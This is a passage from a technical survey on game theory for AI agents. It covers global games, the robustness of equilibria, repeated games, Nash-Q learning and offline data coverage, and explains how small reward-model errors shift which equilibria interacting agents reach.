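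But then an agent with an estimate slightly above 0.030 has to consider that the other agent's estimate may be below 0.030. This rules out investing at every estimate below 0.057, and the next round of the argument extends that range to 0.081. After 36 rounds the range includes 0.4, and it keeps growing towards 0.5. The same argument in reverse starts with estimates above 1, at which agents always invest, and works down to 0.5.

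The two arguments both lead to a cutoff of 0.5. If both agents invest whenever their estimates are above k, an agent with an estimate of exactly k thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not, so it expects k − 0.5 from investing. An agent at the cutoff must be indifferent between investing and not investing, so k = 0.5.

At θ = 0.4, both estimates lie between 0.38 and 0.42, so neither agent invests and both get 0. Agents that shared exact knowledge of θ could have earned 0.4 each. More accurate reward models don't help, because the cutoff is 0.5 however small the errors are. At θ = 0.6, the same doubt leads both agents to invest and earn 0.6 each, while agents that shared exact knowledge could end up in the equilibrium where neither invests. Both agents earn more when both invest than when neither does if θ is above 0, so the doubt harms them when θ is between 0 and 0.5 and helps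 them when it is between 0.5 and 1.

This is consistent with the 2ε theorem, since not investing is an exact equilibrium at θ = 0.4. The margin condition does not protect the better equilibrium because it compares two games whose payoffs the agents know. Here an agent needs a rule for every estimate its reward model might give. Not investing is dominant at some estimates, and this affects the choice at neighbouring estimates, which in turn affects the choice at the estimates next to those.

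Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two agents and two actions each, agents play the *risk-dominant* equilibrium as the noise vanishes. In a symmetric game like this one, that means each agent takes the action that is better when the other is equally likely to take either action.

With many agents, Morris and Shin found that a simple rule gives the right answer. Each agent assumes the share of others who invest is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and takes the best action on that assumption. If the payoff from investing is θ − 1 plus the share of others who invest, the cutoff is again 0.5. If the payoff is instead θ when at least 80% of the others invest and θ − 1 otherwise, each agent assumes a 20% chance of success and the cutoff rises to 0.8, so projects that need wide participation are the most vulnerable to doubt.

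Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to any number of agents and actions, provided that the actions are strategic complements. The outcome may then depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which developers rarely know for a reward model. The equilibrium can still be unique when agents don't know how good their signals are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) gives an example in which cautious agents have only one reasonable strategy if their signals are of unknown quality, but several equilibria if they know that the signals are worthless.

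### Sharing estimates

If both agents use the same reward model and know that they do, the doubt disappears and both equilibria return. A rough public estimate can have the same effect. In Morris and Shin's model with normal errors, if the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, a public estimate of θ with a standard deviation of 0.07 is precise enough to allow several equilibria again when the estimate is close to 0.5. The public estimate is less precise than a private one, but each agent knows that the other has seen it. So if two firms want their agents to cooperate, a mediocre benchmark that both can see may help more than better private reward models.

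The agents could also tell each other their estimates. Suppose that each agent gets an extra δ when the other invests, whatever it does itself. According to Morris and Shin, if δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both agents report truthfully and invest exactly when this is best for both. If δ is positive, an agent that doesn't plan to invest still wants the other to invest, so it has a reason to exaggerate its estimate. In that case, no equilibrium with truthful reports achieves the best outcome.

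### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that private confirmations are a poor substitute for public information. In a version that uses the investment game, θ is 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and only agent 1 sees which. If θ is 0.4, agent 1's computer automatically sends a message. Agent 2's computer confirms it, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The agents then decide whether to invest.

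If agent 2 receives nothing, the probability that θ is −0.4 is 2/3, so it doesn't invest. If agent 1 sends a message and receives no reply, the probability that its message got lost is also 2/3, and in that case agent 2 won't invest. Agent 1 can expect at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 from investing, so it doesn't invest either. The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a thousand, so neither agent invests even though both know that θ is 0.4, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels.

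If the other possible value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, both agents always invest, by the reverse argument. So after the same long exchange of messages, the agents do the opposite because of a value of θ that they both know is false.

### The structure theorem

The mail game is an instance of a general result in Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives repeated deletion of every action that is not a best response to any belief about which of their remaining actions the others will take. At a commonly known θ of 0.4, both investing and not investing are rationalizable.

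The theorem concerns changes to the agents' beliefs. Each agent has a first level of belief about the payoffs, a second level about the other agents' beliefs, and so on without end. The theorem states that for any rationalizable action in a model with finitely many possible payoffs and beliefs, and any number of levels k, there is another model in which the agent's first k levels of belief are almost the same but that action is its only rationalizable one. The action remains the only rationalizable one after any small enough further change in beliefs.

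In the investment game, suppose an agent believes that θ is 0.4 and that the other agent will invest. We can replace the second belief with the belief that the other agent is convinced that θ is 1.2. The first agent's belief about θ hasn't changed, but it now has to expect the other to invest, so investing is its only rationalizable action. Making the same replacement one level higher leaves the first two levels of belief unchanged, and so on. Weinstein and Yildiz show that the replacement also works in games with more agents and actions, after a slight change in beliefs to break ties.

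The proof needs a *richness assumption*, which is that every action of every agent is strictly dominant under some possible payoff function. The argument starts from agents who are convinced of such a payoff function, like the agent convinced that θ is 1.2. The payoff function need not be likely or even true, as long as it isn't common knowledge that it is false, meaning that all the agents rule it out, all know that they all rule it out, and so on.

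The theorem undermines rules for choosing among equilibria, such as "agents will play the equilibrium that is best for all of them". Under richness, a developer who inspected both reward models and learned what each agent assumes about the other, down to the tenth level, still could not rule out any rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that beliefs with only one rationalizable outcome are *generic*, meaning that such beliefs exist arbitrarily close to any others and that small changes preserve the uniqueness. They caution that this is a topological statement and doesn't mean that other beliefs are improbable.

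In interactions without a fixed end, sufficiently patient agents can reach almost any feasible payoffs in some equilibrium, as long as each gets more than it could secure by itself. This result is known as the *folk theorem*. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2009) prove that each such combination of payoffs is also the only rationalizable outcome under some slight change in the agents' beliefs. This holds even if the agents have common knowledge that they are playing a repeated game with a particular discount factor, and are uncertain only about the payoffs in each round.

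The agents in this result also expect the outcome that occurs, which the original theorem didn't guarantee. For example, when a prisoner's dilemma is played twice, some slight change in beliefs makes cooperating first and then copying the other agent's first move the only rationalizable plan. But if both agents hold those beliefs and cooperate twice, each must be surprised by the other's first move, because only unexpected cooperation could change its view of the payoffs enough to make cooperating in the last round worthwhile.

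### Equilibria that survive doubt

In the mail game, the false value of θ had a prior probability of one half. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, studied games in which the payoffs are almost certain to be the stated ones. They call an equilibrium *robust* if every such game has an equilibrium in which the agents behave almost the same way.

For each agent, there is a lowest probability of the others playing their part in an equilibrium at which the agent still wants to play its own. It is sufficient for robustness that these probabilities add up to at most 1. At θ = 0.4, an agent prefers not to invest if the other refrains with a probability of at least 0.4. The sum for two agents is 0.8, so not investing is robust. Investing requires a probability of at least 0.6 for each agent, so the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails. At θ = 0.6 the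 sums are reversed, and investing is robust. With ten identical agents, the condition requires each to be willing to play its part even if it believes there is only a 10% chance that all the others will play theirs.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Morris and Shin cite a result by Takashi Ui that in a potential game, the outcome with the highest value of the common objective is robust under a slightly weaker definition of robustness. But some games have no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris constructed one that has none even though it has only one Nash equilibrium, which is strict. That equilibrium stays unique under small payoff errors that all agents know about, so doubt about others' payoffs can change the outcome when the errors alone would not.

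In *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019) use a stricter test, which requires every equilibrium of every such uncertain game to be close to the original one. Under mild continuity conditions, a Nash equilibrium passes this test if and only if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. Qualifying games include several models of competition between firms, and two-player constant-sum games whose only Nash equilibrium involves no randomisation. The effort model with b between −1 and 1 also qualifies if efforts are bounded, because it is a potential game with a strictly concave objective.

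Both definitions assume that each agent's payoffs are very likely to be exactly as stated, but may be far off when they are not. But a typical reward model is slightly wrong nearly all the time. In the cooperation game, where cooperating was dominant by 0.01, mutual cooperation is the only correlated equilibrium and satisfies both definitions, but a constant error of 0.02 eliminated that equilibrium. A developer therefore needs a payoff margin large enough to withstand small, constant errors, as well as robustness to doubt.

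The agents don't need perfect common knowledge to reach the better outcome at θ = 0.4. Morris and Shin describe a result that makes both investing an equilibrium if each agent is at least 60% sure that the payoffs are those for θ = 0.4, at least 60% sure that the other is 60% sure of this, and so on through all levels. A public announcement can create such beliefs, but private estimates can't, however accurate they are. In the model with normally distributed errors, the agents can't share this kind of belief that θ is above a given number at any required probability over 50%, because an agent whose estimate is just high enough always thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's estimate is too low.

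### Objections to the worst cases

*On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (Penta, 2013) argues that richness is often too demanding. In an auction, it would require that even absurd bids could be dominant, so bidders could not take for granted that everyone knows the rules or prefers to pay less. If firms can credibly rule out some payoffs, fewer outcomes are fragile. In the investment game, if it is common knowledge that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, no estimate makes either action dominant. The elimination argument then has no first step, and always investing is an equilibrium.

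Penta also shows that fragility often returns under much weaker assumptions. It is enough for an action to be the unique best response to actions that can be dominant, or to actions already reached in this way. In Penta's example, two people each propose 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 as the amount of a public good. The average becomes the actual amount, and both want that amount to be as close as possible to an uncertain ideal. Only the proposals 0 and 1 can be dominant. But someone who thinks that the ideal is ¼ and that the other person will propose 0 should propose ½, and similar steps lead to ¼ and ¾. The full structure theorem therefore holds without any artificial payoffs.

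The most recent results concern games with several moves. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) drops the richness assumption and gives exact conditions under which every rationalizable strategy can become the only rationalizable one. Checking these conditions requires only finite calculations. When the conditions fail, some predictions still hold despite doubt. One is *strong rationalizability*, under which an agent that sees an unexpected move keeps looking for an explanation in which the other agent acted rationally.

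Wang also considers two agents that are unsure whether they can see each other's actions. A robust prediction then is that each agent either does what it would do if it moved first and the other could see its move, or responds optimally to the other doing so. If θ = 0.4 is common knowledge in the investment game, a visible first mover would invest and the other would follow, so the only predicted outcome is that both invest. Uncertainty about what others can see thus favours joint investment, which uncertainty about their reward models eliminated, so a developer needs to know which kind of uncertainty the agents have.

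Another objection is that no agent reasons through so many levels. The elimination argument took 36 rounds to reach 0.4 with an error of 0.02, and would take about 340 with an error of 0.002. An agent that stops after five rounds has ruled out investing only at estimates below 0.10. Wang cites work by Heifetz and Kets and by Germano and colleagues, who found that sharper robust predictions become possible if agents also doubt each other's rationality or ability to reason. But limited reasoning doesn't necessarily preserve the better outcome, because Morris and Shin's simple rule gives an agent the same cutoff without any reasoning about beliefs.

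Many AI agents adapt to observed behaviour and don't reason about beliefs. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) points out that the standard theory assumes agents cannot directly observe one another's actions. Suppose two agents play the investment game repeatedly at θ = 0.4, and each responds to how often the other has invested. Each agent keeps investing as long as the other has invested in more than 60% of past rounds, so a pair that starts by investing continues.

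The result is different if the agents train on many projects with different values of θ, and each has only its own estimate of θ. They first learn not to invest at estimates below 0. Investing then often fails at estimates just above 0, so they stop investing there too, and in this way they learn the steps of the elimination argument by trial and error. If the training projects include values of θ below 0 and above 1, the agents should end up with a cutoff near 0.5. The range of training projects therefore matters as much as the agents' ability to reason.

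### Misreading other agents' behaviour

When agents learn from others' behaviour, small misjudgements of the others' preferences can have large effects. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) analyses a large population of agents that want to learn an unknown fact, such as the quality of a product. Each agent gets one private signal about the fact at the start. In every later period, it meets a random other agent and sees which of two actions that agent takes. An agent's action depends on its beliefs about the fact and on its tastes, which for AI agents would come from their reward models.

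If the agents know how tastes vary in the population, they all learn the true quality. But for any quality level, an arbitrarily small error in their view of others' tastes can make almost all of them become certain of that level, whatever the true quality is.

For example, suppose a product's quality q lies between 0 and 1, and a share 0.3 + 0.4q of agents buy it when everyone is convinced its quality is q. The agents think this share is 0.298 + 0.404q, which is never off by more than 0.002. If they believe q is 0.8, 62% of them buy, but they expected 62.12%. A quality of 0.797 fits better, so they lower their estimate. Fewer of them then buy, and the share is again slightly lower than they expected. Roughly speaking, their estimate keeps falling until it reaches 0.5, where the actual and expected shares are both 50%. If their estimate starts below 0.5, it rises to the same point.

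The true quality plays no part in this process, because the agents' early private signals lose influence and the behaviour they observe depends only on other agents' beliefs. Frick and colleagues describe this learning as *decoupled* from the truth. But if a single agent had the same misperception and watched buyers who know the true quality, it would make only the first mistake. If the true quality were 0.8, it would settle on 0.797.

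Some misperceptions have less extreme effects. For a broad class of them, Frick and colleagues show that the possible quality levels fall into a finite number of intervals, and agents become certain of a single value within each interval. Learning is also less fragile when there are fewer possibilities to distinguish. With a finite number of quality levels, agents learn the truth as long as their misperception is below some threshold, but this threshold shrinks to zero as the number of levels grows. A designer might therefore do better to have agents learn whether a supplier is good or bad rather than its exact quality.

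The result assumes that agents don't learn from their own payoffs. Bohren and Hauser found that small misperceptions do little harm in other models of social learning. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference to those models' assumption that rules out decoupling. Regular direct evidence about the true state, such as measured product quality, could keep AI agents' beliefs tied to it.

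## Errors in repeated and long interactions

In almost all one-shot games, small enough payoff errors move the equilibria only slightly. This is not always true when agents move several times, because an agent is indifferent between plans that lead to the same outcome, whatever the rewards are.

### Plans for situations that never arise

*Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs* (Takahashi and Tercieux, 2020) gives a two-move example that can be read as a negotiation. Agent 1 either accepts an even split, which gives each agent a payoff of 2, or demands more. If it demands more, agent 2 can refuse, and both get 1, or give in, and agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 0. Refusing is better for agent 2, so agent 1 accepts the split. These plans form the game's only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, meaning that each agent's plan is optimal from every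 point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

Because agent 1 accepts the split, agent 2 never has to carry out its plan, and a plan to give in would also earn it 2. The equilibrium margin is therefore zero, even though agent 2 would earn 1 more by refusing an actual demand than by giving in.

A reward model that scores only final outcomes cannot break this tie, because both plans lead to the same outcome. If its error is below 0.5, it also ranks the options correctly at each move, so the subgame-perfect equilibrium does not change. But agent 2's reward model might also score agent 2's written plan, adding 0.02 to a plan to give in because it sounds more agreeable. If agent 1 always accepted the split, agent 2 would plan to give in, and agent 1 would then demand more. This learned game has only one equilibrium, in which agent 2 plans to give in half the time and agent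 1 demands more 2% of the time.

Doubt about agent 1 can have the same effect even if agent 2's reward model is perfect. Takahashi and Tercieux suppose that, with a small probability, agent 1 is an unusual type that always demands more, and that agent 2 does better by giving in to this type. If an ordinary agent 1 never demanded more, agent 2 would take any demand as proof that agent 1 was unusual and would give in. But then an ordinary agent 1 could get 3 by demanding more. So the original plans are not an equilibrium, however small the probability of the unusual type. If that probability is 2%, there is an equilibrium in which agent 2 gives in half the time and an ordinary agent 1 still accepts the split 98% of the time.

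In this example, agent 2's plan changes a lot but the outcome hardly changes. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome changes too. Agent 1 can again accept a reward of 2 for each agent. If it declines, both agents choose between two projects at the same time, and each agent has a different favourite. If they choose the same project, the agent who favours it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they choose different projects, both get 0. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, agent 1 accepts the 2 because it expects that they would otherwise both choose agent 2's favourite project, which would give agent 1 only 1.

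Now suppose there is a tiny chance that agent 1 is a type that always declines the 2 and chooses its own favourite project. An ordinary agent 1 would never decline a guaranteed 2 to get 1 from the other project, so declining signals that agent 1 will choose its favourite. Agent 2 then does best to choose that project too. An ordinary agent 1 therefore always declines, and agent 2 gets 1 instead of 2.

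Takahashi and Tercieux also prove that almost every finite sequential game has at least one outcome that survives all sufficiently small doubts of this kind. If agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, there is almost always exactly one such outcome, the *backward induction* outcome, found by solving the last move first and working back to the start.

### Cooperation and patience

In repeated interactions, plans for situations that never arise can keep agents cooperating. Suppose two agents play this prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end.

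| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With a *trigger strategy*, an agent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If both agents use it, each earns 3/(1−γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

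γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

No other strategy can sustain permanent cooperation at a lower γ, because no punishment can hold an agent below the 1 per round it can always secure by defecting.

If the reward model scores the temptation to defect at 5.2 instead of 5, the discount factor needed to sustain mutual cooperation rises to 2.2/4.2 ≈ 0.524. For agents with γ = 0.51, cooperating earns 6.12 in true rewards and defecting earns 6.04, but the reward model scores defecting at 6.24. The agents therefore cannot sustain mutual cooperation, even though the true game supports it. They could still take turns exploiting each other, which remains an equilibrium and gives them true rewards of 6.76 and 3.45. If they always defect instead, each gets only 2.04. The Nash gap does not measure this loss, because permanent defection is also an exact equilibrium of the true game.

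Smaller errors are enough if they affect several payoffs. If the reward model scores the temptation payoff and mutual defection 0.02 too high and mutual cooperation 0.02 too low, the threshold is already 0.51. At that threshold, an agent that defects in the true game loses exactly the discounted 2ε bound, 2 × 0.02/(1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.08.

Cooperation withstands much larger errors when agents are more patient. With γ = 0.9, it survives any error below 0.8, because an agent that defects once loses the benefits of cooperation in many later rounds. A developer who chooses the discount factor for training can therefore protect cooperation by raising it. Errors can also create cooperation. If the reward model scores the temptation payoff at 4.8, the discount factor needed for cooperation falls to about 0.474, and agents with γ = 0.48 can cooperate even though the true game does not support it.

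### When the end is known

If both agents know that the prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, but a very small change to these assumptions can alter it.

*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) shows that firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce can collude if they accept nearly optimal responses to one another and their industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. The same happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both agents use trigger strategies for 100 rounds, the best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 2 in total, or 0.02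 per round. Cooperation throughout is therefore an approximate equilibrium with slack 0.02 in average reward, and it gives each agent 3 per round instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

A reward error can make cooperating throughout an exact equilibrium. Suppose a reward model scores whole transcripts of a 100-round game by their average reward. The true average is 3.00 for cooperating throughout and 3.02 for defecting only in the last round. If the model scores the first 0.01 too high and the second 0.01 too low, both get 3.01, and neither agent gains by defecting. A model that scores each round separately would need errors of 1 to remove the incentive, because defecting in the last round gains 2 in that round. Errors of the same size per round can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether the model scores rounds or whole transcripts.

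Agents that optimise perfectly can also cooperate if one of them might be limited to a fixed strategy. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose there is a small chance that agent 1 can play only *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action. They prove that the number of rounds in which either agent defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length.

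To see why, suppose there is a 2% chance that agent 1 always plays tit-for-tat, and n rounds remain. If an ordinary agent 1 departs from tit-for-tat, agent 2 learns that it is ordinary, and both defect from then on. Agent 1 then gains at most 4 compared with mutual defection. If agent 1 has kept to tit-for-tat so far, agent 2 can cooperate until it sees a defection. Agent 2 then earns an extra 2 in every round if agent 1 always plays tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 in total if it doesn't, so agent 2 expects to gain at least 0.04n − 1.

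If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, its total stays within 5 of agent 2's, so its gain also grows with n. For these payoffs, the proof shows that agent 1 gains at least 0.04(n − 2) − 8 by continuing to cooperate. This is more than 4 while over 302 rounds remain, so an ordinary agent 1 always plays tit-for-tat during that time. Agent 2 then loses by defecting, and the proof shows that at most about 1,610 rounds include a defection, even in a game of a million rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are far from tight.

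Even if agent 2 knows that agent 1 is ordinary, agent 1 still imitates tit-for-tat and agent 2 plays along, as long as agent 1 is not certain that agent 2 knows.

A reward model that scores each round separately cannot turn an agent into a tit-for-tat player, because tit-for-tat depends on earlier rounds. Kreps and colleagues also consider agents that each believe there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. In one equilibrium, these agents cooperate until the last few rounds, but always defecting can also be an equilibrium. If only one agent's payoffs are in doubt, both always defect. Separate reward models that each have a small chance of greatly overrating cooperation could therefore help two firms' agents cooperate, but the same doubt about only one of the agents would not.

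Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments and found that it predicted behaviour well. Doubt about the number of rounds can have similar effects. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when the agents' common knowledge of this number is even very slightly imperfect.

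These results are compatible with Takahashi and Tercieux's theorem, which implies that permanent defection persists under small enough doubts in any prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Takahashi and Tercieux explain that they fix the length of the game and make the doubt smaller, while models of reputation fix the doubt and make the game longer. A 2% doubt might have little effect over a few rounds but still lead to cooperation in nearly all of a million rounds. A developer therefore needs to know how long the agents will interact to judge whether a doubt is negligible.

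### Late errors and early decisions

Backward induction also works in Markov games with a fixed end. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game. Its equilibrium gives every agent a *continuation value*, the reward it can expect from that state onward. Adding these values to the previous step's rewards makes each state at that step a one-shot game too, and the process repeats back to the first step.

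A single agent takes its best action, so its continuation value changes by no more than the largest error in any action's value. But in a game, the continuation value depends on which equilibrium the agents select, and a tiny error can change which one they select.

If going first in the narrow aisle is worth 1.01 to warehouse robot 1 instead of 1, the robots get 1.01 and 0.4 in the equilibrium where robot 1 goes first, and 0.4 and 1 in the one where robot 2 does. A rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest total chooses the first, at 1.41 against 1.40. If the reward model scores robot 2's payoff from going first at 1.02 instead of 1, the second total becomes 1.42 and the rule chooses the second equilibrium. Robot 1's continuation value then drops by 0.61, from 1.01 to 0.4, which is about 30 times the reward error of 0.02.

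The game can be extended with an earlier step in which robot 1 decides whether to fetch a parcel, which reduces its payoff by 0.5. If it doesn't, the robots never meet and both get 0. If robot 1 expects the first equilibrium, it fetches the parcel and gets 0.51 overall. If it expects the second, it doesn't fetch the parcel, because it would end up with -0.1. An error of 0.02 at the last step has therefore kept the robots from meeting and lowered welfare from 0.91 to 0. Yet the Nash gap is zero before and after, because letting robot 2 go first is also an exact equilibrium of the true aisle game. In a longer game, robot 1's changed decision would alter the continuation values at even earlier steps.

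### Q-learning with equilibria

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate *Q-values*, the total rewards an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Nash-Q learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman developed, extends this to several agents. After the agents take joint action a in state s and arrive in state s′, it updates agent i's estimate by

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − β)Qᵢ(s, a) + β[rᵢ + γ·Nashᵢ(Q(s′))],

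where β is the step size, rᵢ the reward and Nashᵢ(Q(s′)) agent i's payoff in a selected equilibrium of the one-shot game that the Q-values define at s′. If the selection jumps, so does the target of the update.

The classic convergence result holds only under conditions that rule out such jumps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), either every one-shot game met during learning must have an outcome that is best for all agents, or every one must have a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent loses if the others deviate. The agents must also consistently use these equilibria. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) proves that under these conditions, an error of ε in the Q-values changes an agent's equilibrium payoff by at most ε, just as for a single agent. The aisle game has neither kind of equilibrium. According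 to the survey, learning can diverge if agents select different equilibria for their updates.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves convergence under a weaker condition for games with a fixed end. The payoffs from the selected equilibria only have to change continuously near the final Q-values. This condition holds, for example, if all equilibria of each final one-shot game give the same payoffs.

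The modified aisle game meets this weaker condition because the totals of 1.41 and 1.40 differ, so a small enough change in the Q-values doesn't change the selection. But the theorem is about estimation errors that vanish as the agents gain experience. More experience doesn't remove the reward model's error of 0.02, so Nash-Q would converge to the wrong selection.

Small differences between agents' reward models can also prevent coordination. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) considers two agents that each get 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. The usual equilibrium selection rules pick the first action when α is below 1 and the second when it is above 1. If one agent's reward model estimates α at 0.99 and the other's estimates it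 at 1.01, and each agent applies such a rule separately, they choose different actions and both get 0.

Gonzales and colleagues replace Nash equilibria with a smoother kind in which agents are averse to risk and choose better actions more often than worse ones. If the smoothing and risk aversion are strong enough, there is only one such equilibrium, and it moves at most in proportion to the payoff error. But this stability can lower the agents' payoffs. In the example with α = 1, smoothing without risk aversion gives a unique equilibrium only if it makes both agents choose at random between the two actions, and they then get 0.5 on average instead of 1. In a test game where agents could hunt stag together or catch hares alone, the most risk-averse agents caught hares and earned about 20 as a team, while less cautious ones earned about 60.

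Even exact Q-values may not determine how agents should act. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes pairs of turn-taking games, with only two agents and two states, that have the same Q-values but different equilibria. Each game has a single equilibrium in which actions depend only on the current state, and its value differs between the two games. Q-values can show that an agent is indifferent between two actions, but not how often it must take each to keep the other agent indifferent. So no method that computes policies of this kind from Q-values alone can solve both games. On these games, value iteration that selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff ends in a repeating cycle of policies.

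### Regular Markov perfect equilibria

*A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2010) extends the notion of a regular equilibrium from one-shot games to Markov games. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, strategies depend only on the current state and are optimal from every state onward. Given the continuation values, the agents play a one-shot equilibrium in each state. Doraszelski and Escobar combine the indifference conditions from these one-shot games into one system of equations. The equilibrium is *regular* if the system's matrix of derivatives with respect to the strategies has full rank. Every slightly different game then has exactly one equilibrium close to the original, and this equilibrium changes smoothly with the rewards, discount factors and transition probabilities.

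One of their examples is a market too small for two firms. Each firm earns 1 per round if it is alone and nothing if both stay, and it can leave at any time for a payment of 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which each firm leaves with a probability of 11.1% per round. If a reward model scores the payment at 5.02, this probability rises only to 11.2%.

Doraszelski and Escobar prove that all Markov perfect equilibria of almost all Markov games with finitely many states and actions are regular. Ties between plans that differ only in unreached states don't prevent an equilibrium from being regular, because the definition compares actions in each state separately. In the negotiation game, refusing is better by 1 in the state after a demand, so the subgame-perfect equilibrium is regular even though agent 2 never reaches that state.

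As in one-shot games, regularity protects only against small enough errors. Trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma also form a regular equilibrium if we treat "nobody has defected yet" and "someone has defected" as two states. The equilibrium is regular at both γ = 0.51 and γ = 0.9, but an error of 0.2 in the temptation payoff is enough to end cooperation at γ = 0.51 and not at γ = 0.9.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play. Both equilibria of the modified aisle game are regular, and robot 1's continuation value jumped only because the selection rule switched between them. Doraszelski and Escobar suggest that after a small change, agents are likely to play the equilibrium that develops continuously from the old one, but they leave open when learning would lead agents to it. An algorithm could follow this suggestion by keeping the equilibrium it selected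 earlier for as long as it exists. In the aisle game, the reward error would then have left robot 1's continuation value unchanged. But this only helps if the equilibrium selected first was a good one.

Doraszelski and Escobar show that regular equilibria survive small private shocks to the agents' payoffs if each shock is independent of all earlier ones. But a reward model's errors usually persist from one round to the next, so an unexpected action can reveal how an agent will behave later. This is how small doubts changed agent 2's plan in the negotiation and produced cooperation in the long prisoner's dilemma.

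## Which data a reward model needs when agents interact

In the cooperation game, the errors that turned cooperation into defection affected only the outcomes in which one agent defects alone. Even exact data on mutual cooperation and mutual defection would therefore fit the true game and the learned game equally well. If annotators only compare successful and failed teamwork, the reward model can get the agents' incentives wrong even if every answer is correct.

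Researchers in *offline learning* study what a fixed dataset must contain for a developer to find a good policy without collecting more data. The dataset must contain more for several agents than for one.

### Pessimism for one agent

A single agent can do well even if its reward model is inaccurate for most actions. Suppose that the true reward r(a) of each action a lies within w(a) of the estimate r̂(a). The uncertainty w(a) is small for actions that are common in the data and large for the others. A pessimistic agent takes the action â for which the lower limit r̂(a) − w(a) is highest. If a* is the truly best action, then

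r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − w(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − w(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2w(a*).

The maximum loss depends only on w(a*), the uncertainty about the best action. If w(a*) is 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.04, even if it knows nothing about the other actions. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate has this guarantee only if the error is at most 0.02 for every action.

Cui and Du (2022) note in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that pessimism also works over many steps. It is enough for the data to cover the states the best policy visits and the actions it takes there.

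In a game, pessimism about unfamiliar actions can mislead an agent. If the agent assumes the worst about every unfamiliar deviation, it will conclude that almost any familiar behaviour is an equilibrium.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two zero-sum games to prove that data on the equilibrium alone are not enough. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, which player 2 tries to minimize.

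| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays up | 0.5 | 1 in game A, 0 in game B |
| Player 1 plays down | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is up and left in game A, and down and right in game B. Suppose the data contain countless examples of these two outcomes and none of the other two. The data then include the equilibrium of each game, but the reward is 0.5 for both outcomes in both games, so the data are not enough to determine which game the players are in. If player 1 plays up with probability p and player 2 plays left with probability q, the Nash gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in game A and (p + q)/2 in game B. The two gaps add up to 1, so whatever strategies a learning method returns, the Nash gap is at least 0.5 in one of the games.

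### Coverage conditions

Cui and Du compare three conditions on the data.

- *Single-policy coverage* means that the data include every state and joint action that occurs in an equilibrium.
- *Unilateral coverage* means that the data also include everything that can happen when one agent changes its strategy and the others keep theirs.
- *Uniform coverage* means that the data include every joint action in every state.

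In a one-shot game with five agents, ten actions each and an equilibrium without randomisation, single-policy coverage requires data on 1 outcome, unilateral coverage on 46 and uniform coverage on 100,000. In longer games, a deviation can lead to states that the agents never reach in equilibrium. For example, if two agents sustain cooperation with trigger strategies, unilateral coverage requires data on the mutual defection that would follow a first defection, even though neither agent ever defects while both keep to their strategies.

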